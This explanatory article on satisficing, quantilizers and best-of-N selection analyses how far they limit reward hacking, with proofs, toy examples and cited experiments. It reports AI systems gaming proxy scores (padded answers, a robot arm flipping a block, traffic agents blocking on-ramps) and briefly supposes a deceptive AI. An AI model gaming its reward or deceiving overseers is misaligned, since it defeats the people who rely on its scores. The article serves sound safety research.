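# Satisficing selection rules in deployed systems and how much they reduce proxy exploitation

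## What counts as a satisficing selection rule, and what counts as exploiting a proxy?

A satisficing selection rule accepts an option once its score is good enough, whereas a maximizing rule takes the option with the highest score. The difference matters most when the score only approximates what the people who run the system want, because an option can then rank first because of flaws in the score. Satisficing rules, or close relatives of them, are used in language models that draw each word from a shortlist, in lotteries among grant applications that pass review, and in public tenders that go to the bid nearest the average.

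Suppose a company's chatbot writes 100 draft answers to a customer's question, a second program scores them, and the customer sees the draft with the top score. The scorer was trained on ratings from people who tended to prefer longer answers, because longer answers usually contained more, so it learned to reward length. This does no harm for 99 of the drafts, but the other one repeats itself for three pages, gets the highest score, and is shown to the customer. The numbers are invented, but the bias is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions language models that wrote very long answers after optimization against such a scorer, even where people would have preferred a short one.

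### Proxies, pools and best-of-N

The score in this story is a proxy, a measurable number that a system selects by in place of the true objective. The true objective here is an answer that helps the customer, and usually nobody can measure the true objective at the moment of choice. The 100 drafts are the base pool, the set or distribution of options from which the rule selects. The scoring program is a reward model, a trained model that scores another model's output to indicate, for instance, which response a user would probably prefer.

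Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as widely used but vulnerable to reward hacking, the usual name in AI research for exploiting a faulty score. When N is 1 there is no selection, and selection for a high score gets stronger as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a very good one, but also that the scorer badly overrates one of them. In the pattern the paper studies, true quality rises with N, peaks, and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

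### Simon's idea, and three rules that share its name

The economist Herbert Simon described the satisficing agent in 1955 and named the behaviour in 1956. He wanted a model of choice that creatures with limited information and computing power could carry out, and was not concerned with faulty scores. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of work on the idea, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) identify two components. The first is the aspiration level, the minimum a chooser will accept, and the second is search, through which the chooser finds options or learns what they would lead to. The aspiration level can change. For example, someone who has looked at several houses and found none acceptable may lower it and keep looking.

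They conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows every option, every outcome and all the probabilities. It can do better than elaborate optimizing methods when nobody can foresee the outcomes or compute the best option. Selection by a proxy doesn't fit neatly into either case. The company can easily find the highest score among 100 drafts, so computational difficulty doesn't justify settling for a lower one. The case for "good enough" has to rest on the company not knowing where its scores are wrong.

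People now use the word for several different procedures:

- **Stop at the first option that passes.** This is closest to Simon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines a "satisficer" in just this way, as an agent that selects the first action above some threshold.
- **Threshold-then-randomize.** The rule keeps every option above a cut-off and draws one of them at random. The quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction q of the base pool, is the best-studied version, and it comes with a mathematical limit on how much expected error selection can add.
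- **Soft best-of-N.** The rule samples N outputs and draws one with a probability that rises with its score. In the version that Khalaf and colleagues analyse, an output with score $r_i$ has probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. With λ near zero all N outputs are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule turns into ordinary best-of-N.

Three drafts with scores of 1, 2 and 3 show how the rules differ. With a threshold of 2, the stop-at-first rule returns whichever of the two passing drafts came up first, while threshold-then-randomize gives each a one-half chance. Soft best-of-N with λ = 1 has no threshold and picks the drafts with probabilities of about 9, 24 and 67 percent. If the top-scoring draft is the padded one, this rule still returns it about two times in three.

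When options arrive in random order, choosing the first option that passes is equivalent to choosing at random among all that pass, because each passing option is equally likely to come first. The two rules differ once someone can influence the order. Soft best-of-N is not strictly a satisficing rule, because it has no threshold for "good enough". It belongs in the comparison because it reduces reliance on the top score in a different way, and because language model researchers have tested it more than the rules with a threshold.

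### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cannot observe the goal G, so admits only states of the world where a metric M reaches some cut-off c. This cut-off is a pass mark, as in a satisficing rule, and it creates the selection pressure that leads to Goodhart's law in the model. A satisficing rule therefore still applies selection pressure, though less than a maximizing rule.

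*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If the score equals true quality plus random error, then options with high scores tend to have high quality and also lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team chosen on height alone: height does go with ability, but the chosen players will disappoint anyone who expected the general trend to hold as strongly for them. Gao and colleagues put a formula to it. When quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, and each averages zero, an option with score s has expected quality

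$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of a high score is luck on average, so a score of 3 implies an expected quality of 1.5. But expected quality still rises with the score. If such noise were the proxy's only defect, the maximizer would still make the best available choice, and a satisficing rule would only lower expected quality.

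That conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and metric determines which form applies, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law. Intuitively, when the discrepancy has a long tail, an extremely high score is more likely to reflect a large error than real success at the goal.

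*Extremal* failure happens when selection picks options outside the range where the proxy was reliable. The length bonus is an example. Among answers of ordinary length, longer ones may well have been better, but the three-page draft lies outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Gao and colleagues found that true scores in their experiments rose and then fell, which simple noise cannot produce, and they attribute this pattern mainly to extremal failure. Satisficing has its most obvious rationale here, because a rule that seldom picks extreme options is less likely to leave the range where the proxy works.

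*Causal* failure can occur only when someone changes the world, rather than just choosing among options that already exist. *Embedded Agency* points out that umbrellas are associated with rain, but carrying one does not make it rain. Similarly, a teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure of learning without students learning any more. Picking among existing drafts cannot cause this kind of failure, but training a model to produce higher-scoring drafts can.

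*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call supposed history, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it.

Passive error here means mistakes in the proxy that nobody planted, which include noise, extremes and causal mistakes. Strategic manipulation is the deliberate change of entries or scores by someone who knows or guesses the selection rule, as with the cobra breeders. The resulting errors can look the same. Manheim and Garrabrant note that adversaries often provoke an extremal failure on purpose or make ordinary noise worse, so a padded answer might be an accident or a trick. The two differ in that passive errors stay where they were when the owner changes the rule, while manipulators read the new rule and adjust.

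AI systems in training fall near this boundary. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block upside down instead. This counts as passive because nobody planted the error and the arm had no knowledge of any rule, even though a search process led directly to it. Gao and colleagues (2022) judged their own models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, but warned that more capable systems might do so and that their results could then no longer hold.

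### Measuring exploitation

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy and a true objective "hackable" if there are two policies (complete ways of behaving) such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true objective ranks the other higher. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) outranks cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

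The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may randomize freely, the only unhackable pairs of reward functions are trivial ones, where the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every real proxy is therefore hackable. We cannot use this result to distinguish good selection rules from bad ones, because it establishes only that exploitation is possible, not how often a given rule leads to it or how much harm follows.

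Researchers can use three quantities to compare selection rules. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy score and true score as the extent to which a model exploits the proxy. They could compute this gap because they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. The second quantity is the share of bad picks, which is more useful when options are clearly either sound or bad. The third is the loss of honest quality from accepting less than the best, meaning how much worse the sound options that a rule accepts are than the best sound option available.

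The chatbot example can illustrate all of these with a few more invented numbers. Suppose the scorer rates the 99 honest drafts exactly right. Their quality averages 50 out of 100, the nine best average 90, and the best is 95. The padded draft scores 99, but its actual quality is 10.

| Rule | Chance of the padded draft | Average score | Average true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all 100 | 1% | 50.5 | 49.6 | 0.9 |
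| Random draw from the top ten | 10% | 90.9 | 82.0 | 8.9 |
| Highest score | 100% | 99.0 | 10.0 | 89.0 |

When the draft drawn from the top ten isn't the padded one, the customer gets an answer with an average true quality of 90, five points below the 95 that was available.

The satisficing rule looks much better than the maximizer. Compared with a random draw from the whole pool, it returns the padded draft ten times as often but adds 32 points of quality. Both comparisons are necessary because any rule can reduce exploitation relative to the maximizer by becoming more random. A rule that ignored the scores altogether would remove nearly all exploitation, but it would also make the scorer useless. The comparison with a random draw shows whether selecting on the proxy still improves true quality. If true quality under a satisficing rule is lower than under a random draw, the owner should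 switch the scorer off.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this baseline into their definition of reward hacking. They require the proxy and true reward to correlate under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and define hacking as when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. The proxy is average speed, and the true objective is short total commuting time. The cars optimized for speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely while the cars behind them never got on. The base policy scored −2.28 on the true objective, in thousands. Optimizing for speed lowered the score by about 55, to −57.38, while training on the true objective, which is impossible in practice, raised it by 1.35, to −0.93.

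*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is laxer than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition is arguably too lax in one respect, because a rule that has passed its peak and lost most of its gains does not count as hacking if it still beats the unselected draw. Khalaf and colleagues would count it, since for them hacking begins wherever further selection lowers true quality.

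Manipulation complicates both baselines because it changes the pool. If someone learns that the company draws from the top ten and adds nine more padded drafts, all scoring 99, padded drafts fill the top ten and the random draw gives no protection. Even an unselected draw would now return one about 9 percent of the time. A test on a fixed pool can measure protection against passive error, but to measure protection against manipulation, a researcher has to compare the pools of drafts people submit under each rule once they know about it.

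## What protection does random choice from the top of a pool guarantee?

Drawing at random from the top of a pool limits expected harm, wherever the proxy's errors lie. Jessica Taylor proved this in the paper that introduced the quantilizer, written for a 2016 workshop. She was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), a draw from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected harm of a random draw from the whole pool, and a draw from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. The proof takes a few lines, and the guarantee can fail when its assumptions don't hold.

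### The cap and its proof

Write $p(a)$ for the probability of option $a$ in the base pool. A quantilizer gives probability zero to everything below the top fraction q of the pool, and makes everything above that cut-off 1/q times as likely as before. (An option that straddles the cut-off gets only part of the increase.) So the probability $Q(a)$ that the quantilizer picks any given option obeys

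$$Q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of option $a$: the amount by which the proxy overrates it, counted as zero where the proxy is right or too pessimistic. Multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all options:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the pool's. The argument works without knowing where the proxy's errors are or why it makes them, but costs must never be negative, and $p$ must describe the pool the rule actually draws from.

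No rule with the same guarantee gets a higher average score than a quantilizer. Suppose the owner requires expected cost to be at most 1/q times the pool's, whatever the costs turn out to be. A single option might carry all the cost, so the rule can pick that option at most 1/q times as often as a random draw from the pool would. The owner doesn't know which option that is, so the limit applies to every option. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within these limits because it gives the top-scoring option as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

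The quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, where exploits are most likely, because the guarantee has to hold however harm is distributed across the pool, including when it is concentrated just below the very top. Dropping the top 0.1 percent from a top-10-percent draw lowers the average score and raises the cap from 10 to about 10.1. An owner with good reason to think that errors cluster at the extreme may still do better by trimming it, but would be relying on that belief rather than on the theorem.

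### The same cap for finite samples

A chatbot's owner cannot list every possible answer and keep the best tenth, but can draw N answers and choose among them. Any rule that draws N options independently from the pool and returns one of them can return option $a$ only if $a$ is among the draws. Each draw produces $a$ with probability $p(a)$, so the rule returns $a$ with probability at most $N\,p(a)$, which gives a cap of N. This bound applies to both best-of-N and soft best-of-N.

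If the rule draws uniformly from the top k of the N samples, the cap falls to N/k. Each sample has probability $p(a)$ of being $a$, and the rule then picks that sample with probability at most 1/k. Summing over all N samples gives at most $N\,p(a)/k$. Sampling 100 answers and drawing uniformly from the best ten therefore has the same cap as an exact draw from the top 10 percent of the pool.

So best-of-N has a guarantee of this kind. With N = 10, the cap is 10, the same as for a top-10-percent draw. With N = 1,000, the cap is 1,000, so the guarantee gives little protection unless exploits are extremely rare.

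### A worked example

Suppose the pool has 10,000 equally likely options, with proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The ten highest-scoring options are exploits. Each does 100 points of hidden harm, so its true value is about zero. Every other option's score equals its true value.

| Rule | Cap | Chance of an exploit | Expected hidden cost | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
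| One unselected draw | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Draw from the top 10% | 10 | 1% | 1 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1% | 1 | 90.9 | 89.9 |
| Draw from the top 1% | 100 | 10% | 10 | 99.5 | 89.5 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 63 | 99.9 | 36.7 |
| Highest score | 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The two quantilizers cause exactly as much harm as their caps allow, because all the harm comes from options at the very top of the ranking. Best-of-1,000 causes less harm than its cap allows, because 37 percent of the time its samples include no exploit.

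Best-of-10 runs the same risk as the top-10-percent draw but scores four points lower. About 35 percent of the time, none of its ten samples comes from the top tenth of the pool. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a theoretical paper on private ways of selecting outputs, gives the probability that best-of-N outscores a fresh draw as N/(N+1), which is 90.9 percent for N = 10.

In this pool, the average true value of a draw from the top fraction q is roughly $100 - 50q - 0.1/q$, as long as q is at least 0.001. The $50q$ term is the value lost by accepting lower scores, and the $0.1/q$ term is the value lost to exploits. The best q is about 4.5 percent, which gives an average true value of 95.5, but the owner can't find it without knowing the pool's average hidden loss. If there were 100 exploits instead of 10, the proxy scores would look the same, but the best q would be about 14 percent, and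 an owner who had settled on the top 1 percent would pick an exploit every time.

Here, true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues also describe cases where it rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises. When there is a single peak, an owner who can measure true quality on a small sample can search for the peak efficiently.

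### Planted entries, repeated choices and pools with no good high scorers

Suppose someone who knows the rule adds 500 exploits to the pool, all with top scores. The pool now has 10,500 options, 510 of them exploits. A random draw from the top tenth, which has 1,050 options, picks an exploit about 49 percent of the time, so the expected cost rises from 1 to 49. The inequality still holds, because exploits now make up 4.9 percent of the pool and the quantilizer picks them ten times as often. But the owner cares about the original pool, where the planted options had probability zero, so the inequality doesn't cap the new cost at any multiple of the old one.

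The draw still makes manipulation take more work. Against a maximizer, one planted entry with the highest score is enough. To fill the top tenth, the manipulator needs 1,100 planted entries, and each one adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success. Against a draw from the top 1 percent, 91 entries are enough, so a stricter rule is easier to capture. The extra work matters where each entry costs money or takes weeks to prepare, but hardly at all where a script can submit thousands. The owner can also weight the pool so that every submitter counts equally, however many entries each sends in. The manipulator would then need false identities.

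The guarantee also weakens when the system makes many choices in a row. Suppose a program sets twenty switches, and in the base pool each switch is on or off with equal probability. With q = ½, quantilizing each switch separately means always taking the higher-scoring setting. Suppose also that only one of the 1,048,576 combinations is disastrous, the one with the higher-scoring setting at every switch. The program will choose that combination every time, even though no single setting is more than twice as likely as in the base pool. The caps on the separate choices multiply, so over T choices a sequence can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as in the base pool. If the program instead ranked complete combinations and drew at random from the top half, the disastrous one would have a 2 in 1,048,576 chance of being chosen.

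The multiplication does no harm when each choice has its own cost and the costs add up. A hundred draws from the top tenth of the original pool have a total expected cost of 100, against 10 for a hundred unselected draws, so the factor is still 10. Exploits are still likely to turn up eventually, since the chance of at least one in those hundred draws is 63 percent, compared with 9.5 percent without selection. A cap on each draw is therefore not reassuring if a single exploit would be fatal. Ranking whole plans avoids the multiplication but requires a pool of whole plans, and those in the top fraction can be very hard to find by sampling.

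Quantilizing also fails when the only way to reach a high score is to exploit the proxy. If the original pool of 10,000 contains 1,000 exploits, they fill the top tenth. The cap still holds, because a random draw from the whole pool already has an expected cost of 10 and the quantilizer's is 100, ten times as much. The proxy is a bad one, and any rule that seeks high scores will do badly with it. A larger q would let in options that aren't exploits, but it would lower the average score.

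This problem is less obvious in satisficing rules with a fixed pass mark. If a rule accepts any score above 99.9 in the original pool, only the ten exploits pass, so the rule is a quantilizer with q = 0.001 and a cap of 1,000. The guarantee depends on the share of the pool that passes. Accepting everything within 10 percent of the highest score is riskier still. If the exploits scored 200, the pass mark would be 180 and no honest option would meet it.

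### When to quantilize, imitate or maximize

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which rule has the best worst case. The true objective is the sum of an explicit reward U (the proxy) and an implicit reward I (everything the designer left out). The base pool consists of human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that I averages at least −k over them, because a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it by example. Under this assumption, the best rule depends on how high and how low I can go.

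| What the designer left out | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Can lower the value without limit, but never raise it | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score − k/q |
| Can lower the value by at most c, but raise it without limit | Maximizing or imitating, whichever figure is larger | Highest score − c, or demonstrations' average score − k |
| Can do either without limit | Imitating | Demonstrations' average score − k |

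The first row is Taylor's setting. It gives 95 − 1 = 94 for the worked example, where k = 0.1 and q = 10 percent. A maximizer has no guarantee unless the highest-scoring option is reasonably common among the demonstrations. Carey points out that many methods that add an imitation bonus to the proxy score also have no guarantee, because they still choose a single action. In a continuous range of actions, any single action has probability zero in the pool, so its hidden cost could be any size.

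In the second row, losses are limited to c, which removes the reason for caution. The options a quantilizer picks might all lose the full c, while large hidden benefits among the options it passes over offset those losses in the pool's average. The quantilizer would then do worse than the maximizer, which also loses at most c but starts from a higher score.

For the third row, Carey's proof uses the same offsetting but puts no limit on the size of the hidden losses and benefits. Any rule that differs from imitation picks some option more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. If the first option has a hidden loss and the second a hidden benefit, in proportions that cancel out over the demonstrations, the demonstrators' average doesn't change but the rule's average falls. Making the loss and benefit larger can lower the rule's average by any amount.

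Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. When the omitted part can raise an option's value by up to c, Carey's bound for the quantilizer falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$. With c = 10 and q = 10 percent, the guarantee drops by 90 points, from 94 to 4. In the worst case, every option in the lower nine-tenths is 10 points better than its score, and every option in the top tenth is 91 points worse. The average error is still only −0.1, so the proxy looks nearly unbiased over the pool. A scorer biased toward long answers could produce a mild version of this, since it underrates good short answers as well as overrating padded ones. The remedy is to estimate the average overrating alone, without letting underratings offset it. In this example the average overrating is 9.1, which would have revealed the problem.

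According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers also do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Ordinary behaviour may then be acceptable on balance because large benefits cancel large harms. A quantilizer can lose those benefits while keeping the harms, multiplied by up to 1/q.

### Why a limit on average divergence is not enough

Developers who train a language model against a reward model commonly penalize it for drifting away from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

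$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where Q is now the original distribution and P the new one. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. A quantilizer's divergence from its pool is $\log(1/q)$, or about 2.3 for the top 10 percent using natural logarithms. One might expect a small KL divergence to give similar protection in return. But it limits an average, while the quantilizer's cap applies to every option.

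*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some new distribution has an average score above M and a divergence from the original below ε. Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t rises. The construction raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c, and lets t grow. The outputs scoring above t add at least about c to the average score, because they have probability c/t and each scores more than t, while the divergence they cause shrinks to zero.

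Suppose the chance of a score above t is $1/t^3$ for t of at least 1, so the average score is 1.5. Outputs that score above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. If a new distribution raises that probability to one in 10,000, the average score goes up by 150, to about a hundred times what it was, while the KL divergence is only about 0.003. A quantilizer with that divergence would only discard the worst 0.3 percent of the pool. The new distribution makes the extreme outputs $10^{14}$ times as likely as before, and no quantilizer with an ordinary q could do that.

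When the high scores come from errors in the proxy, true utility may not rise at all. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the proxy score goes to infinity while true utility ends up no higher than the original model's. If the errors are light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence does bound the average proxy score. If the errors are also independent of true utility, and true utility is light-tailed and has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

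The tails also matter for threshold rules. Kwa and colleagues analyse a rule that accepts any option scoring at least t, which they note could represent a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. Let the score be true value V plus an independent error X whose tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than V's. As t rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the pool's average, because nearly every option that passes does so because of a huge error. If the tail of X instead falls off faster than any exponential, average true value rises without limit, provided that V has no upper limit. A satisficing rule with a very high threshold can therefore do little better than a random draw from the whole pool. A quantilizer with a fixed q keeps its cap under heavy tails, as long as the pool's average overrating is finite.

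Soft best-of-N is more sensitive to the shape of the errors. *Privacy Without Regret* proves that when errors are normally distributed, the average error in best-of-N's pick grows without bound as N increases, while that of a noisier variant levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$, where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the errors and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With heavy-tailed errors, soft best-of-N has no ceiling of this kind, because as N grows, the exponential weight on the largest score dominates the other weights and the rule turns into ordinary best-of-N.

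Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that were approximately normally distributed across 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model, though its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would get unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and would raise average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find worse strings, and they warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

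Light-tailed errors do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are not independent. They construct a proxy with light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality. The proxy is accurate for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. Nearly all the highest scores then come from mediocre options with large positive errors, so raising the threshold never gets the owner anything better than mediocre.

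### Objections about cost and about the pool

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that quantilizers justify the computation they require. The obvious way to build one is to sample repeatedly from a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing, and keep the best results. Reaching the top thousandth of the pool takes about 1,000 samples, which gives about ten bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the sampling. Jermyn expects the same computing power to be more useful for training a larger model for longer. One reply below the post is that the developer could do the sampling once and train a second model to imitate the filtered outputs. That seems to avoid the repeated sampling, but the second model only approximates the filtered distribution, and Carey notes that the theorems apply to the exact quantilizer and not to a learned approximation.

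Jermyn also objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying generative model to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. The same commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than an unselected draw, for tasks where the pool is in fact safe and mild filtering is enough. That is the right comparison, but the reply limits the method to tasks that ordinary behaviour already nearly accomplishes. If a solution occurs once in a billion draws from the pool, a rule with a cap of 100 will find it at most once in ten million attempts.

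The guarantee depends mostly on the pool being safe, and nobody knows how to specify a distribution of harmless actions. Jermyn's candidate is a language model prompted to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model may instead portray someone who merely believes himself to be good. As q shrinks, the selection also draws on rarer kinds of author, which might include a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant, well-meaning biologist. Another commenter suggests keeping the request modest and training the model on its own outputs, so that its idea of a fairly good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn agrees that this is better than asking directly for a superhuman researcher, but thinks a gradual path could still lead to a dangerous model.

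An agent told only to reach some level of performance might build a maximizer to do the work, because maximizing is an effective way to pass a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top of a pool, will tend to avoid this if such delegation would be highly unusual in the pool.

Testing can only partly establish that a pool is safe. Suppose one option in a billion does a trillion units of hidden harm. The pool's average harm is then 1,000 units, but a million test draws would have a 99.9 percent chance of missing every such option, and the owner would conclude that the pool was harmless. The reference entry *Quantilization* on the online forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

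*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) corrects the scores used in best-of-N instead of changing the selection rule. It assumes that the reward model is accurate on typical answers, and subtracts a penalty that is small for these and large for unusual ones. If the penalty is always at least as large as the reward model's overestimate, corrected scores never exceed true quality, and picking the highest-scoring answer is safe. The method therefore needs a reliable detector of unusual answers, and it will miss an exploit that looks typical.

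## Did random choice from the top of a pool work in simulated tests?

Two early experiments tested quantilizing agents in simulated worlds with a faulty proxy. Quantilizers beat proxy-maximizing agents in both, but did less well against a simpler cautious method. In the experiment with human demonstrations, plain imitation of the human players did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of three tasks.

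Both experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward. The reward it observes is the proxy. The experimenters also track a true reward, which the agent never sees.

### One false reward on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used a grid of 25 tiles. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put, and collects a reward that depends on where it is. The grid has one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 per step, and empty tiles are worth 0.1. A single corrupt tile shows a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0.

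The maximizer was a Q-learning agent, which estimated the future reward from each action and took the action with the highest estimate, except that it moved at random 10 percent of the time. A softmax version picked actions with a probability that rose with the estimate, as soft best-of-N does with outputs. The quantilizing agent wandered until it had visited every tile, listed the tiles whose observed reward was at least δ, then went to one of them at random and stayed there. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

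The table gives average rewards, with standard deviations across runs for the quantilizing agent's true reward. The standard deviations for the two Q-learning agents were about 0.005 or less. The last two rows are calculations from the set-up, not experimental results.

| Agent | Observed, 1 goal tile | True, 1 goal tile | Observed, 2 goal tiles | True, 2 goal tiles | Observed, 4 goal tiles | True, 4 goal tiles |
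|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.934 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.918 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.931 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.926 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.944 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.915 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
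| *Calculated: quantilizing as defined* | 0.950 | 0.45 ± 0.45 | 0.933 | 0.60 ± 0.42 | 0.920 | 0.72 ± 0.36 |
| *Calculated: stay on a random tile* | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.264 | 0.224 |

Both Q-learning agents spent almost all their time on the corrupt tile and earned less true reward than an agent would get by picking a tile blindly and staying there. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent earned between 74 and 85 percent of the available 0.9, depending on δ, which was about three times as much as the blind choice.

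The corrupt tile makes up 4 percent of the grid. When four goal tiles also pass the cut-off, the agent draws from five tiles and lands on the corrupt one 20 percent of the time, which is the fivefold increase that the cap allows for a draw from the top fifth of a pool. With only one goal tile, the agent should land on the corrupt tile half the time.

The quantilizing agent's results vary so much because it picks one tile at random and stays there for the rest of the run. Each run earns close to 0.9 or close to zero, and hardly any earn close to the average of 0.72. Picking a new tile every thousand steps would make results more consistent across runs, but every run would then spend about a fifth of its time on the corrupt tile.

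Everitt and colleagues report that the best cut-off varied with the number of goal tiles, but they don't explain why. By their definition, the choice of cut-off should make no difference, because all three values of δ lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each lets through the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and excludes the empty ones. With two or four goal tiles, the differences are mostly small enough to be due to chance. Each average has a standard error of about 0.04, and the result furthest from its calculated value (0.504 against 0.60) is a little over two standard errors away.

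With one goal tile, chance does not plausibly explain the averages of 0.133 and 0.049, which are about seven and nine standard errors below 0.45. The observed reward of 0.838 at δ = 0.2 is also odd, since an agent that settled on either tile would average at least 0.9. The program that produced these numbers must have departed from the definition. Perhaps it compared learned estimates of the tiles' value, and often only the corrupt tile passed the strictest cut-off. The agent with δ = 0.8 did worse here than a blind choice would have. Everitt and colleagues had taken 0.8 from their theorem, which assumes that high rewards are common, but 23 of the 25 tiles in this version were empty.

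The set-up is also the worst case for a maximizer, because the only corrupt tile shows the highest reward. If that tile had shown 0.85, a Q-learning agent would have had no reason to prefer it to a goal tile, while the quantilizing agent would still have landed on it one time in five when there were four goal tiles. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random. They compare it to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on average but slow on certain orderings. Shuffling helps only if the list might arrive in one of those slow orderings. In their examples of faulty rewards, the errors do coincide with the states the agent prefers.

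### What the agent should randomize over

Softmax Q-learning also chooses at random and gives some weight to lower estimates, yet it earned little more than Q-learning. Everitt and colleagues explain why with a smaller example, in which an agent has ten actions. One leads to a good state worth slightly less than 1, and the other nine lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. A softmax agent spreads its choices over actions, so it ends up in the corrupt state at least nine times in ten, however much randomness it uses. A quantilizer that draws from the two states rather than the ten actions has an even chance of picking the good one.

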